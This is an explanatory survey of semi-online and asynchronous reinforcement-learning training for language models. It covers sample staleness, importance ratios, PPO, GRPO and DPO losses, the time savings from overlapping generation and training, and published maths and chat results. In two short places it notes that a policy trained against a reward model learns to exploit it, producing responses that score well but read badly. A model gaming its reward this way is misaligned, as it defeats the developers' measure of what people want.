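# Semi-online and asynchronous training of language models on their own older samples

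## How generation and training are separated, and why samples become old

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in training a large language model. The model generates responses to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number, and an optimiser changes the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In the simplest arrangement, the model generates a batch of responses and learns from that batch before generating the next. In semi-online training, the copy of the model that generates text receives new weights only once every several updates. In asynchronous training, generation and weight updates run at the same time. Both methods can make better use of the hardware, and in both the model learns partly from responses that an older version of it produced. How old those responses can be before the trained model performs worse, and how much time these methods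 save, have to be measured, and the results vary a good deal with the set-up.

### The loop and its two kinds of reward

The *policy* is the language model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A *rollout* is one response, or one whole episode of an agent using tools, that the policy generates for training. The *learner* is the process that updates the weights, together with the current version of the model it holds.

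Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source training libraries, describes one pass through the training loop in the company's own library, where each phase waits for the previous one to finish. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, generates several responses to each, scores them, calculates how much better or worse each response did than the other responses to the same prompt, computes a gradient and updates the weights. It then copies the new weights into the engine that generates text.

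That last copying step exists because generation and training run best on different software. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that a library built for generation produced text 12 times faster than a popular training library on a model of 7 billion parameters. Many systems therefore keep two copies of the weights, one in each kind of software, and the designer has to choose how often to update the generating copy. A rollout's *behaviour policy* is the version of the model that generated it. Training is *on-policy* if the behaviour policy and the learner are the same version, and *off-policy* otherwise.

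The scores come from either a trained model or a program that checks answers. For open-ended requests with no single right answer, developers train a *reward model* on judgements of which of two responses is better, then use it to score new responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used a reward model of 8 billion parameters for ordinary chat requests. Where a program can check the answer, the result of the check serves as a *verifiable reward*, usually 1 or 0. For maths problems, the same group used a checking tool that accepts 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer.

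A reward model is only an approximation of what people prefer, and a policy that trains against it for long enough finds responses that score well and read badly. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response and r the reward. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, commonly the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Many runs with verifiable rewards drop the penalty. They also tend to have much longer responses, which take more time to generate. Noukhovitch and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens in their chat experiment, whereas Hugging Face gives a range of 8,000 to 64,000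 tokens for a single maths or coding rollout. Hugging Face estimates that generating a batch of 512 rollouts of 32,000 tokens each with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 3.7 hours on one H100 GPU.

### PPO, GRPO and the importance ratio

Policy-gradient methods weight each token by an *advantage*, a number that is positive if the token or response did better than expected and negative if it did worse. In the form that Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives it, the change to the weights is

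$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient points in the direction that makes token $y_t$ more likely, and the advantage $A_t$ sets the sign and size of the step. The derivation takes an average over responses drawn from the current policy $\pi_\theta$. If an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ generated them, the average runs over the wrong distribution. The standard repair multiplies each term by the *importance ratio*, the current model's probability of a token divided by the behaviour policy's probability of it:

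$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

A token that has become twice as likely since generation is under-represented in the old sample, so it counts double.

Large ratios make for large and erratic updates. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), for years the standard algorithm, limits them by clipping:

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\min\Big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\Big)$$

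With a typical ε of 0.2, PPO's clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token with a positive advantage is more than 1.2 times as likely as it was at generation, it contributes no gradient because the objective is flat. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once it is less than 0.8 times as likely. In both cases, the policy has already changed the token's probability in the direction the reward favored.

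The clip does not limit the weight of a token from a bad response when the token's ratio is high. If the ratio has climbed to 5, the minimum in the formula selects the unclipped term, so the token enters the update at five times its normal weight. This can happen with old data, but only if the policy has moved some way since it generated the text. On fresh data the ratio starts at exactly 1, where the clip has no effect.

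PPO gets its advantages from a second network that predicts the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) does without that network. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and judges each against the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 2 of 8 responses to a maths problem are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the prompt teaches nothing. The full objective puts these advantages into PPO's clipped term and subtracts the KL penalty:

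$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\Big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

No response in a group has an advantage until the slowest member has finished, which will matter when it comes to idle hardware.

Both methods apply the ratio token by token. The reward, though, usually belongs to the whole response, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So the ratio for the response is a product as well:

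$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\rho_t$$

Small differences in token probabilities multiply over the length of a response. If every token in a 500-token response has a ratio of 1.01, the whole response has a ratio of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. At 0.99 per token, it is about 0.007. Neither per-token ratio is near the values at which PPO clips, so PPO doesn't clip any of the tokens even when the response becomes about 145 times as likely as it was.

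That case is pessimistic because it assumes every token drifts in the same direction. If the 1% differences are independent and equally likely to go up or down, they largely cancel, and the ratio for 500 tokens is typically off by a factor of only about 1.25. Under the same assumption, the factor for 32,000 tokens is about 6. The same change per token is therefore more serious in longer samples, including the long reasoning traces for which the time savings look most attractive.

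Working token by token avoids the enormous product, but Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the proof justifying per-token ratios in PPO does not carry over to GRPO. The proof relies on an advantage for each single step, while GRPO assigns one advantage to the entire response. They therefore confined GRPO to on-policy training and used older samples only with Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), a loss that raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one and can be computed without knowing which policy wrote either. Others run GRPO on older samples whether or not they have a proof.

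### From offline to online, and continuous asynchrony

The *synchronisation interval* s, the number of learner updates between two refreshes of the generating copy, puts most of the arrangements on one scale. Training is *online* at s = 1, where a refresh follows every update. It is *offline* at s = ∞, where the model generates all its responses before training starts. Everything between is *semi-online*. Lanchantin and colleagues tried intervals of 5, 10 and 100. Older "iterative" recipes, which train on a whole dataset before generating a new one, are closer to offline.

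A rollout's *lag* or *staleness*, k, is the number of learner updates made between the weights that generated it and the weights now being trained on it. When the generating copy is refreshed every s updates, the first update after a refresh uses rollouts of lag 0, the next uses rollouts of lag 1, and so on up to s − 1, after which the next refresh returns the lag to 0. The mean lag is (s − 1)/2, so an interval of 10 gives a mean of 4.5 and a maximum of 9, while an interval of 100 gives a mean of 49.5 and a maximum of 99.

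Noukhovitch and colleagues produced the same pattern in a different way. They generated s small batches at once from one version of the model, then updated the model s times, once on each batch. Only the first update is on-policy. The responses' lag is the same whether the system generates them all right after a refresh or as training proceeds, because the generating weights don't change until the next refresh.

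In the simplest form of asynchronous training, the generator works on the next batch while the learner trains on the previous one, so every batch after the first has a lag of one update. With a longer queue between the generator and the learner, several batches can be waiting at once, and the lag varies from rollout to rollout.

| Arrangement | When the generating copy gets new weights | Lag k |
|---|---|---|
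| Offline | Never (s = ∞) | Rises by 1 with every update |
| Semi-online | Every s updates | Climbs from 0 to s − 1, then resets |
| Online | After every update (s = 1) | 0 |
| Asynchronous, one batch ahead | After every update, with the next batch already generated | 1 |
| Asynchronous, longer queue | While other rollouts are waiting or under way | Varies, up to whatever limit the system enforces |

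The table assumes one update per batch. Semi-online training with an interval of 3 and asynchronous training with the generator one batch ahead both have a mean lag of 1, but a third of the semi-online updates are on-policy and none of the asynchronous ones are. Comparisons that report only the mean lag omit this difference.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up in a continuous system before a response is complete from the lag that builds up afterwards, while the response waits in the pool. The first kind mainly affects long responses. Some systems swap the weights in the middle of a response, so its early tokens have an older behaviour policy than its late ones.

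Designers can cap the lag. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025, *Part II*) do this in ROLL Flash, a training system they built at Alibaba. No rollout may start from weights more than a fixed number of updates, $k_{\max}$, behind the learner's. The buffer therefore holds at most $1+k_{\max}$ batches, and the system never generates a rollout that it must later discard as too old. With a low cap, however, the generator or the learner may have to wait for the other.

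Ordinary "online" training is often slightly off-policy already, because many recipes take several gradient steps on each batch before generating again. Lambert gives one to four steps as common and cites DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, at 16. By the definition used here, the last of those 16 steps trains on rollouts of lag 15, even though most people would call the run synchronous. Lag also counts only the number of updates, without measuring how far the model has moved. A model trained at a low learning rate may move less in ten updates than another does in one, so a lag of 10 may not be equally harmful in two different papers.

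### What overlap can save

Running generation and training at the same time is no faster than alternating between them if both jobs scale perfectly with the number of GPUs, because alternating already keeps every GPU busy. Suppose one batch needs 30 seconds of generation and 20 seconds of training when each has the whole pool of GPUs. A synchronous run alternates between the two and takes 50 seconds per batch. If both run at once, with 60 per cent of the GPUs on generation and 40 per cent on training, generation takes 30/0.6 = 50 seconds and training takes 20/0.4 = 50 seconds, so the system still finishes one batch every 50 seconds. A poor split is slower than alternating. With half the GPUs on each job, generation takes 60 seconds and training takes 40, so the training GPUs sit idle for a third of every cycle.

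If one response in the batch is very long, generation can last 55 seconds even though the GPUs have only about 30 seconds of work. Alternating between generation and training then takes 75 seconds. With overlap, GPUs that have finished their short responses can start on the next batch while the long one continues, and the cycle can stay near 50 seconds. The *speed-up*, the time of the synchronous run divided by the time of the asynchronous run, is 1.5, and all of it comes from using hardware that was previously idle.

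Reaching the full speed-up of 1.5 requires training on some older samples. If the generator has to complete each batch before starting the next, the cycle cannot be shorter than the longest response, so it takes 55 seconds (a speed-up of 1.36). The cycle can be five seconds shorter if the longest response is allowed to arrive after the rest of its batch has gone to the trainer.

Periodic refreshing can recover the same idle time without overlapping generation and training. With s = 2, the full pool generates two batches together in 60 seconds, so a 55-second response can finish in that time if it starts early enough. Two updates then take 40 seconds, for a total of 100 seconds, or 50 per batch. The rollouts have lags of 0 and 1. On these idealised numbers, a semi-online run is as fast as an asynchronous one, and its samples are slightly fresher.

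Lu and colleagues put the argument in general terms. Take B responses on W workers, with a mean generation time $\mu_{\text{gen}}$, a longest possible generation time $L_{\text{gen}}$, a mean training time $\mu_{\text{train}}$, and E uses of each response in training. With the best split of the workers, they derive these limits on the time per batch:

$$T_{\text{sync}}\le\frac{B}{W}\left(\mu_{\text{gen}}+E\mu_{\text{train}}\right)+L_{\text{gen}}$$

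$$T_{\text{async}}\le\frac{B}{W}\left(\mu_{\text{gen}}+E\mu_{\text{train}}\right)+\frac{L_{\text{gen}}}{k_{\max}+1}$$

The two differ only in the last term. Allowing more lag spreads the wait for the longest response over more batches, but the benefit shrinks quickly. Raising the limit from 0 to 1 removes half of the term's value at 0, while raising it from 4 to 5 removes a thirtieth of that value.

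Both expressions are upper limits, and a lower upper limit does not guarantee a shorter time, so they do not prove the paper's claim that asynchronous training is inherently more efficient. In the example without a long response, the limits differ but both methods actually take 50 seconds. With the long response, the synchronous limit is 105 seconds but the actual time is 75. The formulas do show that the longest responses are the place to look for savings.

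Measured workloads resemble the case with the long response. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports that generation takes 64 to 82 per cent of a synchronous iteration, and that the share rises with the permitted response length. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports 70 to 80 per cent. A few stragglers take up much of that time. *SortedRL* (2026) describes a batch of 512 in which 80 per cent of the responses finish within 3,000 tokens while 5 per cent can run to the token limit. According to *Seer* (2025), stragglers can take up nearly half of all generation time.

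Adding GPUs does little to speed up generation. A model generates a response one token at a time, so more machines let the system handle more responses at once but don't make any single response faster. *Fast LLM Post-training* reports that doubling the GPUs used for generation sped up training overall by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3. Generation took 70 to 80 per cent of training time, so perfect scaling would have given a factor of 1.5 to 1.7.

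A reported speed-up therefore depends as much on the synchronous run as on the asynchronous one, so the baseline is worth checking in each comparison. In the smaller experiments of Noukhovitch and colleagues, the synchronous run generated text with the slow training library and the asynchronous run used a fast generation library, so part of the gain came from the library rather than from overlapping generation and training. Their larger chatbot experiment used the fast library for both runs but reserved one GPU of eight for generation, which left seven idle whenever the synchronous run generated. Synchronous systems can also be made much faster while still training on fresh samples. Lu and colleagues cut the generation phase in one configuration from 125 seconds to 37 by scheduling every response separately and starting some spare prompts, which leaves much less idle time for asynchronous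 training to recover.

Generation engines may also sit idle some of the time even when generation and training overlap. *TAILROLL* (2026) measured the share of engine time left unused during a generation phase and found that allowing older data did not reduce it. The learner no longer waits, but an engine that has run out of short responses still does. Systems that immediately give such an engine new prompts should have less idle time, so this result probably reflects how a particular system schedules its work rather than asynchrony itself.

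Hugging Face calls asynchronous training the dominant approach for post-training at scale, while *Seer* reports that many practitioners still prefer synchronous training for its convergence and stable rewards. Both can be true if the largest runs have the longest tails and so gain the most from asynchronous training.

Reinforcement learning researchers were trading fresh samples for speed before the practice reached language models. *GAC* (2026) traces this to A3C, a 2016 method for training agents in parallel, which showed that relaxing strict synchronisation lets training scale much further, and to IMPALA (2018), which added importance corrections to contain the drift between the agents that act and the learner. In 2019 came OpenAI Five, the system that mastered the video game Dota 2, whose developers found that stale data slowed learning. Noukhovitch and colleagues write that, until 2024,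 published work on reinforcement learning from human feedback was always synchronous. The alternative that took less compute was to train fully offline, using DPO on a fixed set of preferences. In 2024 several groups, including Xu and colleagues and Tang and colleagues, found that offline training trails online training, apparently because the model gets no feedback on its own current responses. These studies mostly compared fully offline with fully online training, so they provide little evidence about how often the generating copy needs refreshing.

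## Semi-online DPO with periodic refreshing of the generating model

Lanchantin and colleagues used DPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter model offline, online and at several synchronisation intervals in between, on maths problems with a verifiable reward and on chat requests with a reward model. On maths, refreshing the generating copy every 100 updates gave about the same accuracy as refreshing it after every update, and both clearly beat offline training. On chat requests, an interval of 100 was too unstable to use, but intervals of 5 and 10 came close to fully online training on most measures.

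### The DPO loss and the age of its pairs

DPO starts from the usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty. The policy that maximizes this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Turning the right-hand side into probabilities means dividing it by Z(x), its sum over every possible response, which is far too large to compute. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoided it by solving the formula for the reward, which gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. They combined this with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers response $y^+$ to response $y^-$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$. Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference.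 Putting the policy in training in place of π* leaves a loss that needs only a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

The DPO loss doesn't include the behaviour policy's probabilities, because DPO is in effect a classifier. It estimates which of two given responses a judge prefers, and that doesn't depend on how likely any model was to write them, so the pairs don't need reweighting. Given unlimited pairs covering every possible response, and a model flexible enough to fit them, DPO would produce the same policy whatever the source of the pairs.

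Real training sets cover only a small part of the possible responses, and the loss puts little constraint on the rest. The gradient gives another reason why old pairs lose their value:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\;\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}$$

The weight σ(−m) is one half when the policy equals the reference, and it falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Suppose β = 0.1 and each response is 500 tokens long. If training has made every token of the preferred response 3% more likely and every token of the rejected one 3% less likely, m is about 3 and the weight is about 0.05, a tenth of its initial value. The model has little left to learn from that pair, and it may also have stopped producing either response. If a model used to make arithmetic slips and now mostly misreads the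 question, training on pairs from the earlier stage still penalizes the slips. However, the weight can never exceed 1, so an old pair counts at most twice as much as it would have at the start, whereas an importance ratio has no upper bound.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how much fresh pairs can help in a simplified setting, where the policy is log-linear in fixed features and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The analysis uses a coverage number C, which is large when the starting policy's samples reveal little about the target policy. To get within an error e of the target, an offline learner needs on the order of C/e² pairs. A learner that draws new pairs from its latest policy in each round needs on the order of R²/e² or C·log(R/e) pairs, whichever is larger, where R bounds the distance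 between the starting point and the target. A large C therefore multiplies the 1/e² term only for the offline learner.

Their online learner is semi-online by the definition used here, because it draws a large batch and fits the DPO loss to the whole batch before drawing again. If each batch is large enough, the number of rounds it needs grows only with log(R/e). The theorem is about idealised policies and doesn't give a safe value of s for a language model, but it suggests that a modest number of refreshes can capture most of the benefit of fresh data.

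### The training loop

Lanchantin and colleagues' procedure goes as follows.

1. The learner copies its weights to the generating copy, directly from GPU to GPU.
2. The generating copy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch, at a temperature of 1.0, meaning that it samples from the model's own probabilities without sharpening them.
3. The reward model or the answer checker scores each response.
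4. The system forms one pair per prompt. For chat requests it takes the response with the highest score and the one with the lowest. For maths it takes a random correct response and a random incorrect one, and skips the prompt if the responses are all correct or all incorrect.
5. The learner makes one update on the DPO loss.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the learner has made s updates, and the cycle then returns to step 1.

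The system can also run steps 2 to 4 for all s batches at once. In the offline runs, the pairs come from the starting model, which makes the comparison fairer than it would be with an external preference dataset.

All runs began from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model that was already post-trained. The maths problems came from the public NuminaMath collection. The group removed proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems, then set aside 1,980 of the remaining 261,440 problems for validation and 1,980 for testing. In the mixed-task runs, about half of the maths prompts in each batch produced no preference pair. The chat prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and an open reward model called Athene-RM-8B scored the responses. The group used only 1,000 chat prompts over 1,500 updates.

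### Results on maths

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the reported standard error in brackets. Math500 and AMC23 are public sets of competition-style problems.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO (s = ∞) | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
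| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO (s = 1) | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO, on-policy | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

On the NuminaMath test set, which is the largest and has the smallest error estimates, the three DPO runs with refreshing score within 0.3 points of each other and about 3 points above offline DPO. On Math500, the refresh interval of 10 did slightly worse than both 1 and 100, which looks like noise. AMC23 is too noisy to separate the methods. The error estimates come from sampling 50 answers to every problem, so they don't include variation between repeated training runs.

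The gap between offline DPO and the other runs may not be due to fresh samples alone. In the semi-online and online maths runs, the group updated the reference model whenever it updated the generating copy, while the offline run kept its original reference. The comparison among s = 1, 10 and 100 has the same problem, since a longer interval makes both the samples and the reference older. The chat experiments avoid this problem because the reference stayed fixed in all of them.

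### Results on chat requests

Lanchantin and colleagues measured the quality of chat responses on two benchmarks, using two versions of GPT-4 as judges. The AlpacaEval score is how often the judge prefers the trained model's response to a baseline's, corrected for length. ArenaHard uses a similar comparison on harder prompts. The numbers in brackets are standard errors for AlpacaEval and distances to the ends of the 95% interval for ArenaHard.

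| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | ArenaHard, GPT-4-1106 | ArenaHard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 (1.3) | 32.0 (1.55) | 21.3 (−2.2, +1.7) | 27.8 (−2.1, +1.8) |
| Offline DPO (s = ∞) | 53.2 (1.5) | 39.4 (1.68) | 38.3 (−2.8, +2.2) | 38.2 (−2.1, +2.9) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 (1.0) | 61.1 (1.62) | 59.4 (−1.6, +1.4) | 43.0 (−1.6, +1.6) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 (1.2) | 58.5 (1.49) | 60.7 (−1.9, +2.4) | 49.8 (−2.2, +2.2) |
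| Online DPO (s = 1) | 83.1 (1.0) | 62.8 (1.53) | 60.1 (−1.8, +1.6) | 50.4 (−1.7, +1.9) |
| GRPO, on-policy | 75.2 (1.2) | 59.1 (1.40) | 55.0 (−1.7, +1.8) | 54.3 (−1.5, +1.6) |

The two middle columns here are in the opposite order from the paper, which seems to have swapped their headings. Elsewhere the paper gives 32.0 and 62.8 as AlpacaEval scores under GPT-4o, and the form of the errors also suggests a swap.

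Averaged over the two judges, online DPO beats offline DPO by 27 points on AlpacaEval and 17 on ArenaHard. These gaps are much larger than the ones on maths, and they can't come from refreshing the reference model, because it is fixed. The semi-online runs recover most of the gap, except on ArenaHard with GPT-4o as judge, where the run with s = 10 scored 43.0 against 50.4 for online DPO. That difference is well outside the uncertainty intervals, and the run recovers only about 40% of the distance from offline. Under the other judge, the same two models scored less than a point apart. On AlpacaEval, s = 5 did worse than s = 10 under both judges. With one run per setting and no consistent order, the claim that semi-online and online training perform similarly is reasonable, but a loss of a few points at s = 10 is hard to rule out.

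The group also trained models on both tasks, but only with online DPO, so those runs don't test the effect of s. Training on chat alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Mixing chat and math prompts in each batch gave scores of 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge for the latter.

### Why an interval of 100 failed on chat

Lanchantin and colleagues say they tested only intervals of 5 and 10 updates on chat because 32 updates were already a full pass over the data and an interval of 100 proved too unstable with their chat settings. With 1,000 prompts and batches of 32, an interval of 100 would show the learner each prompt about three times, always with competing responses from the same old model. On maths, 100 updates with batches of 64 used 6,400 prompts, about 2.5% of the training problems, so no prompt had to be repeated within an interval.

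Several other settings differed as well, and the paper doesn't test them separately.

| Setting for semi-online and online DPO | Maths | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| KL coefficient β | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Adam's epsilon | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Gradient clipping limit | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Reference refreshed with the generating copy | Yes | No |
| Maximum response length, tokens | 2,048 | 1,024 |
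| Batch size | 64 | 32 |

Both tasks used the same learning rate η, so at a refresh interval of s = 100 the product s × η was 10⁻⁴ in both. This product is a crude measure of how far the policy can move between refreshes, and later GRPO experiments relate it to collapse. A value of 10⁻⁴ caused no trouble on maths but was too large on chat, so the product alone doesn't determine whether an interval is safe.

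The epsilon setting in the Adam optimiser may explain part of the difference. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size plus a small constant, epsilon. With a tiny epsilon, the division cancels out the gradient's size, and a weight can move by about the learning rate, η, even when its gradient is close to zero and mostly noise. Lanchantin and colleagues saw frequent sudden divergence in DPO training and found that a larger epsilon made it rarer. A larger epsilon also slows learning, so they suggest compensating with a higher learning rate or a looser gradient clip.

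A rough calculation suggests that the maths model may have moved a tenth as far in 100 updates as the chat model, or less, despite the identical learning rate. On maths, a clipping limit of 1.0 caps the length of the whole gradient, so with 8 billion weights the root-mean-square gradient per weight is at most about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. That is roughly a ninth of epsilon, so a typical weight moves by no more than about a tenth of η per update. On chat the corresponding gradient is at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, but epsilon is a hundred times smaller than that, so steps can approach the full η. If the maths model did move less, the success of s = 100 on maths depends on small effective steps and may not carry over to a run with ordinary Adam settings.

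### Refreshing the reference model

In the original form of DPO, the reference model stays fixed. Rafailov and colleagues recommended using the model that generated the pairs as the reference, or an approximation if that model isn't available, to limit the mismatch between the two. When the generating model changes during training, following this advice requires changing the reference too.

If the reference and the generating model are refreshed together, the reference is the behaviour policy, and the loss no longer pulls the policy back towards the starting model. The logarithms in the DPO loss become logarithms of whole-response importance ratios, so the loss does contain behaviour probabilities. As the policy drifts in the direction a pair favours, the pair's weight falls below one half, which acts as a soft version of PPO's clip. At s = 1, the policy and the reference are identical at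 every update, so m is zero and every pair has a weight of exactly one half. The gradient is then that of a simple policy-gradient method with an advantage of +β/2 for the preferred response and −β/2 for the rejected one.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) argued for a moving reference in *BPO*, a year before the Meta study. They trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to summarise Reddit posts, give helpful replies and give harmless ones. With a new batch of pairs at every update, moving the reference raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 77.2% to 89.5%. The gain might have come from using a better model as the reference, so they also tried a fixed reference that they had already trained to convergence. It did worse than the moving one, which suggests that the gain came from keeping the reference close to the behaviour policy.

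Moving the reference also made their training unstable. They trained LoRA weights, a small set of added parameters, in place of the full model, and the run with a single set deteriorated early. Training five sets and merging them helped, but having the reference follow a running average of the policy did not. Lanchantin and colleagues used a recent checkpoint as the reference and needed no ensemble.

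On maths, when they left the reference fixed, responses in online DPO became extremely short and the validation reward fell too. Early in training the model's shorter answers were more often correct than its longer ones, so the pairs favoured short responses, and this became extreme in unstable runs. In stable runs the length grew gradually. The group suspects that the distribution of lengths, which peaked at both very short and very long responses, contributed to the collapse, but they don't explain why refreshing the reference prevents it. On chat, responses got longer because the reward model favoured long ones, and the group picked the final checkpoint by a reward adjusted for length.

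Kim and colleagues object to moving the reference on theoretical grounds. If every round reaches its optimum, K rounds multiply the effect of the reward by K:

$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{K\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Ten such rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one at β = 0.01, and with enough rounds the policy produces only the highest-scoring response. A few updates per interval don't reach the optimum, so in practice the effect builds up more slowly. The effect is less harmful when the reward is for a correct answer than when it is a reward model's score, which the policy can exploit. The Meta group refreshed the reference on maths and left it fixed on chat, which fits this reasoning.

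The maths runs lost diversity. The average entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability across tokens, fell sharply in every regime except offline, even where response length stayed stable. The offline exception may not be real, because the group measured entropy on the training responses, which the current model didn't write in offline training. GRPO showed the same fall with a fixed reference, so the moving reference cannot be the only cause. Adding an entropy bonus to the loss did not reliably prevent the fall. Entropy fell less on chat, possibly because reward-model scores vary by degree while a maths answer is either right or wrong.

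*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO with a moving reference and fresh samples can circle indefinitely if the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A reward model or answer checker rules out such cyclic preferences by giving each response a single score, but pairwise judgements from people or from a language model can contain them.

### Earlier iterative training, and how often to refresh

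Iterative DPO predates this work. Developers usually train a preference model, use it to label new responses from the current policy, run DPO on a large set of them, and repeat. *MARGE* (2025) applies this to maths with pairs of correct and incorrect responses, and uses the current policy as the reference in each round. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) finds that iterative DPO consistently outperforms offline DPO, but suggests that part of the advantage comes from better labels, because a separately trained preference model was more accurate on new responses than the preferences implicit in a DPO policy. Better labels can't explain the gap in the Meta experiments, because the same scorer labelled the responses in every regime.

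Xu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the refresh interval by keeping the total number of labelled pairs fixed and varying how often they collected new ones. In the summarisation task, which had 600 updates, their settings correspond to s = 600 (offline), 300, 100, 40 and 1. A single refresh halfway through raised the win rate from 72.0% to 80.2%, a little under half of the gain from refreshing at every update. On helpfulness, it raised the win rate from 82.2% to 89.1%, compared with 93.5% at s = 1. More frequent refreshing generally gave higher win rates, whereas Meta's maths results were flat from s = 1 to s = 100.

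The two findings are compatible. Xu and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, fifty times the Meta group's, so s × η at their shortest semi-online interval was 2 × 10⁻³, compared with 10⁻⁴ at the longest interval that worked for the Meta group. LoRA weights usually take higher learning rates than full weights, so the products aren't strictly comparable, but the Gemma policy probably changed much more between refreshes. Xu and colleagues also used the same reward model to label the pairs and judge the results, so their win rates may partly reflect a better fit to that model's quirks.

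No other group appears to have repeated the sweep over s. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026), on designing protein sequences, uses semi-online DPO because it allows generation and scoring to run in large batches, separately from training. It cites Lanchantin and colleagues for the claim that the method is as effective as online training, but does not test the claim. Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one starting model, with responses of at most 2,048 tokens, and their result covers only DPO because they ran GRPO only on-policy.

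Lanchantin and colleagues argue that a longer interval lets more generation run in parallel, and that the benefit should grow with s and with the compute needed for generation. They used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation in the single-task runs, but they don't report how long any run took in the main text or the appendix, so the accuracy at s = 100 can't be weighed against a measured speed-up.

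## Asynchronous RLHF one update behind

The semi-online experiments with DPO included no timings and used older samples with only one loss. Noukhovitch and colleagues had already worked on both problems in a study first posted in October 2024 and presented at ICLR 2025. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the policy trains against a reward model built from preference judgements. They trained small models on samples of increasing age with four different methods, then built an asynchronous system that trains on samples one update old. Online DPO tolerated old samples best, and a lag of one update did no measurable harm in any of their runs. The time savings are harder to assess because the synchronous runs were slower than they needed to be.

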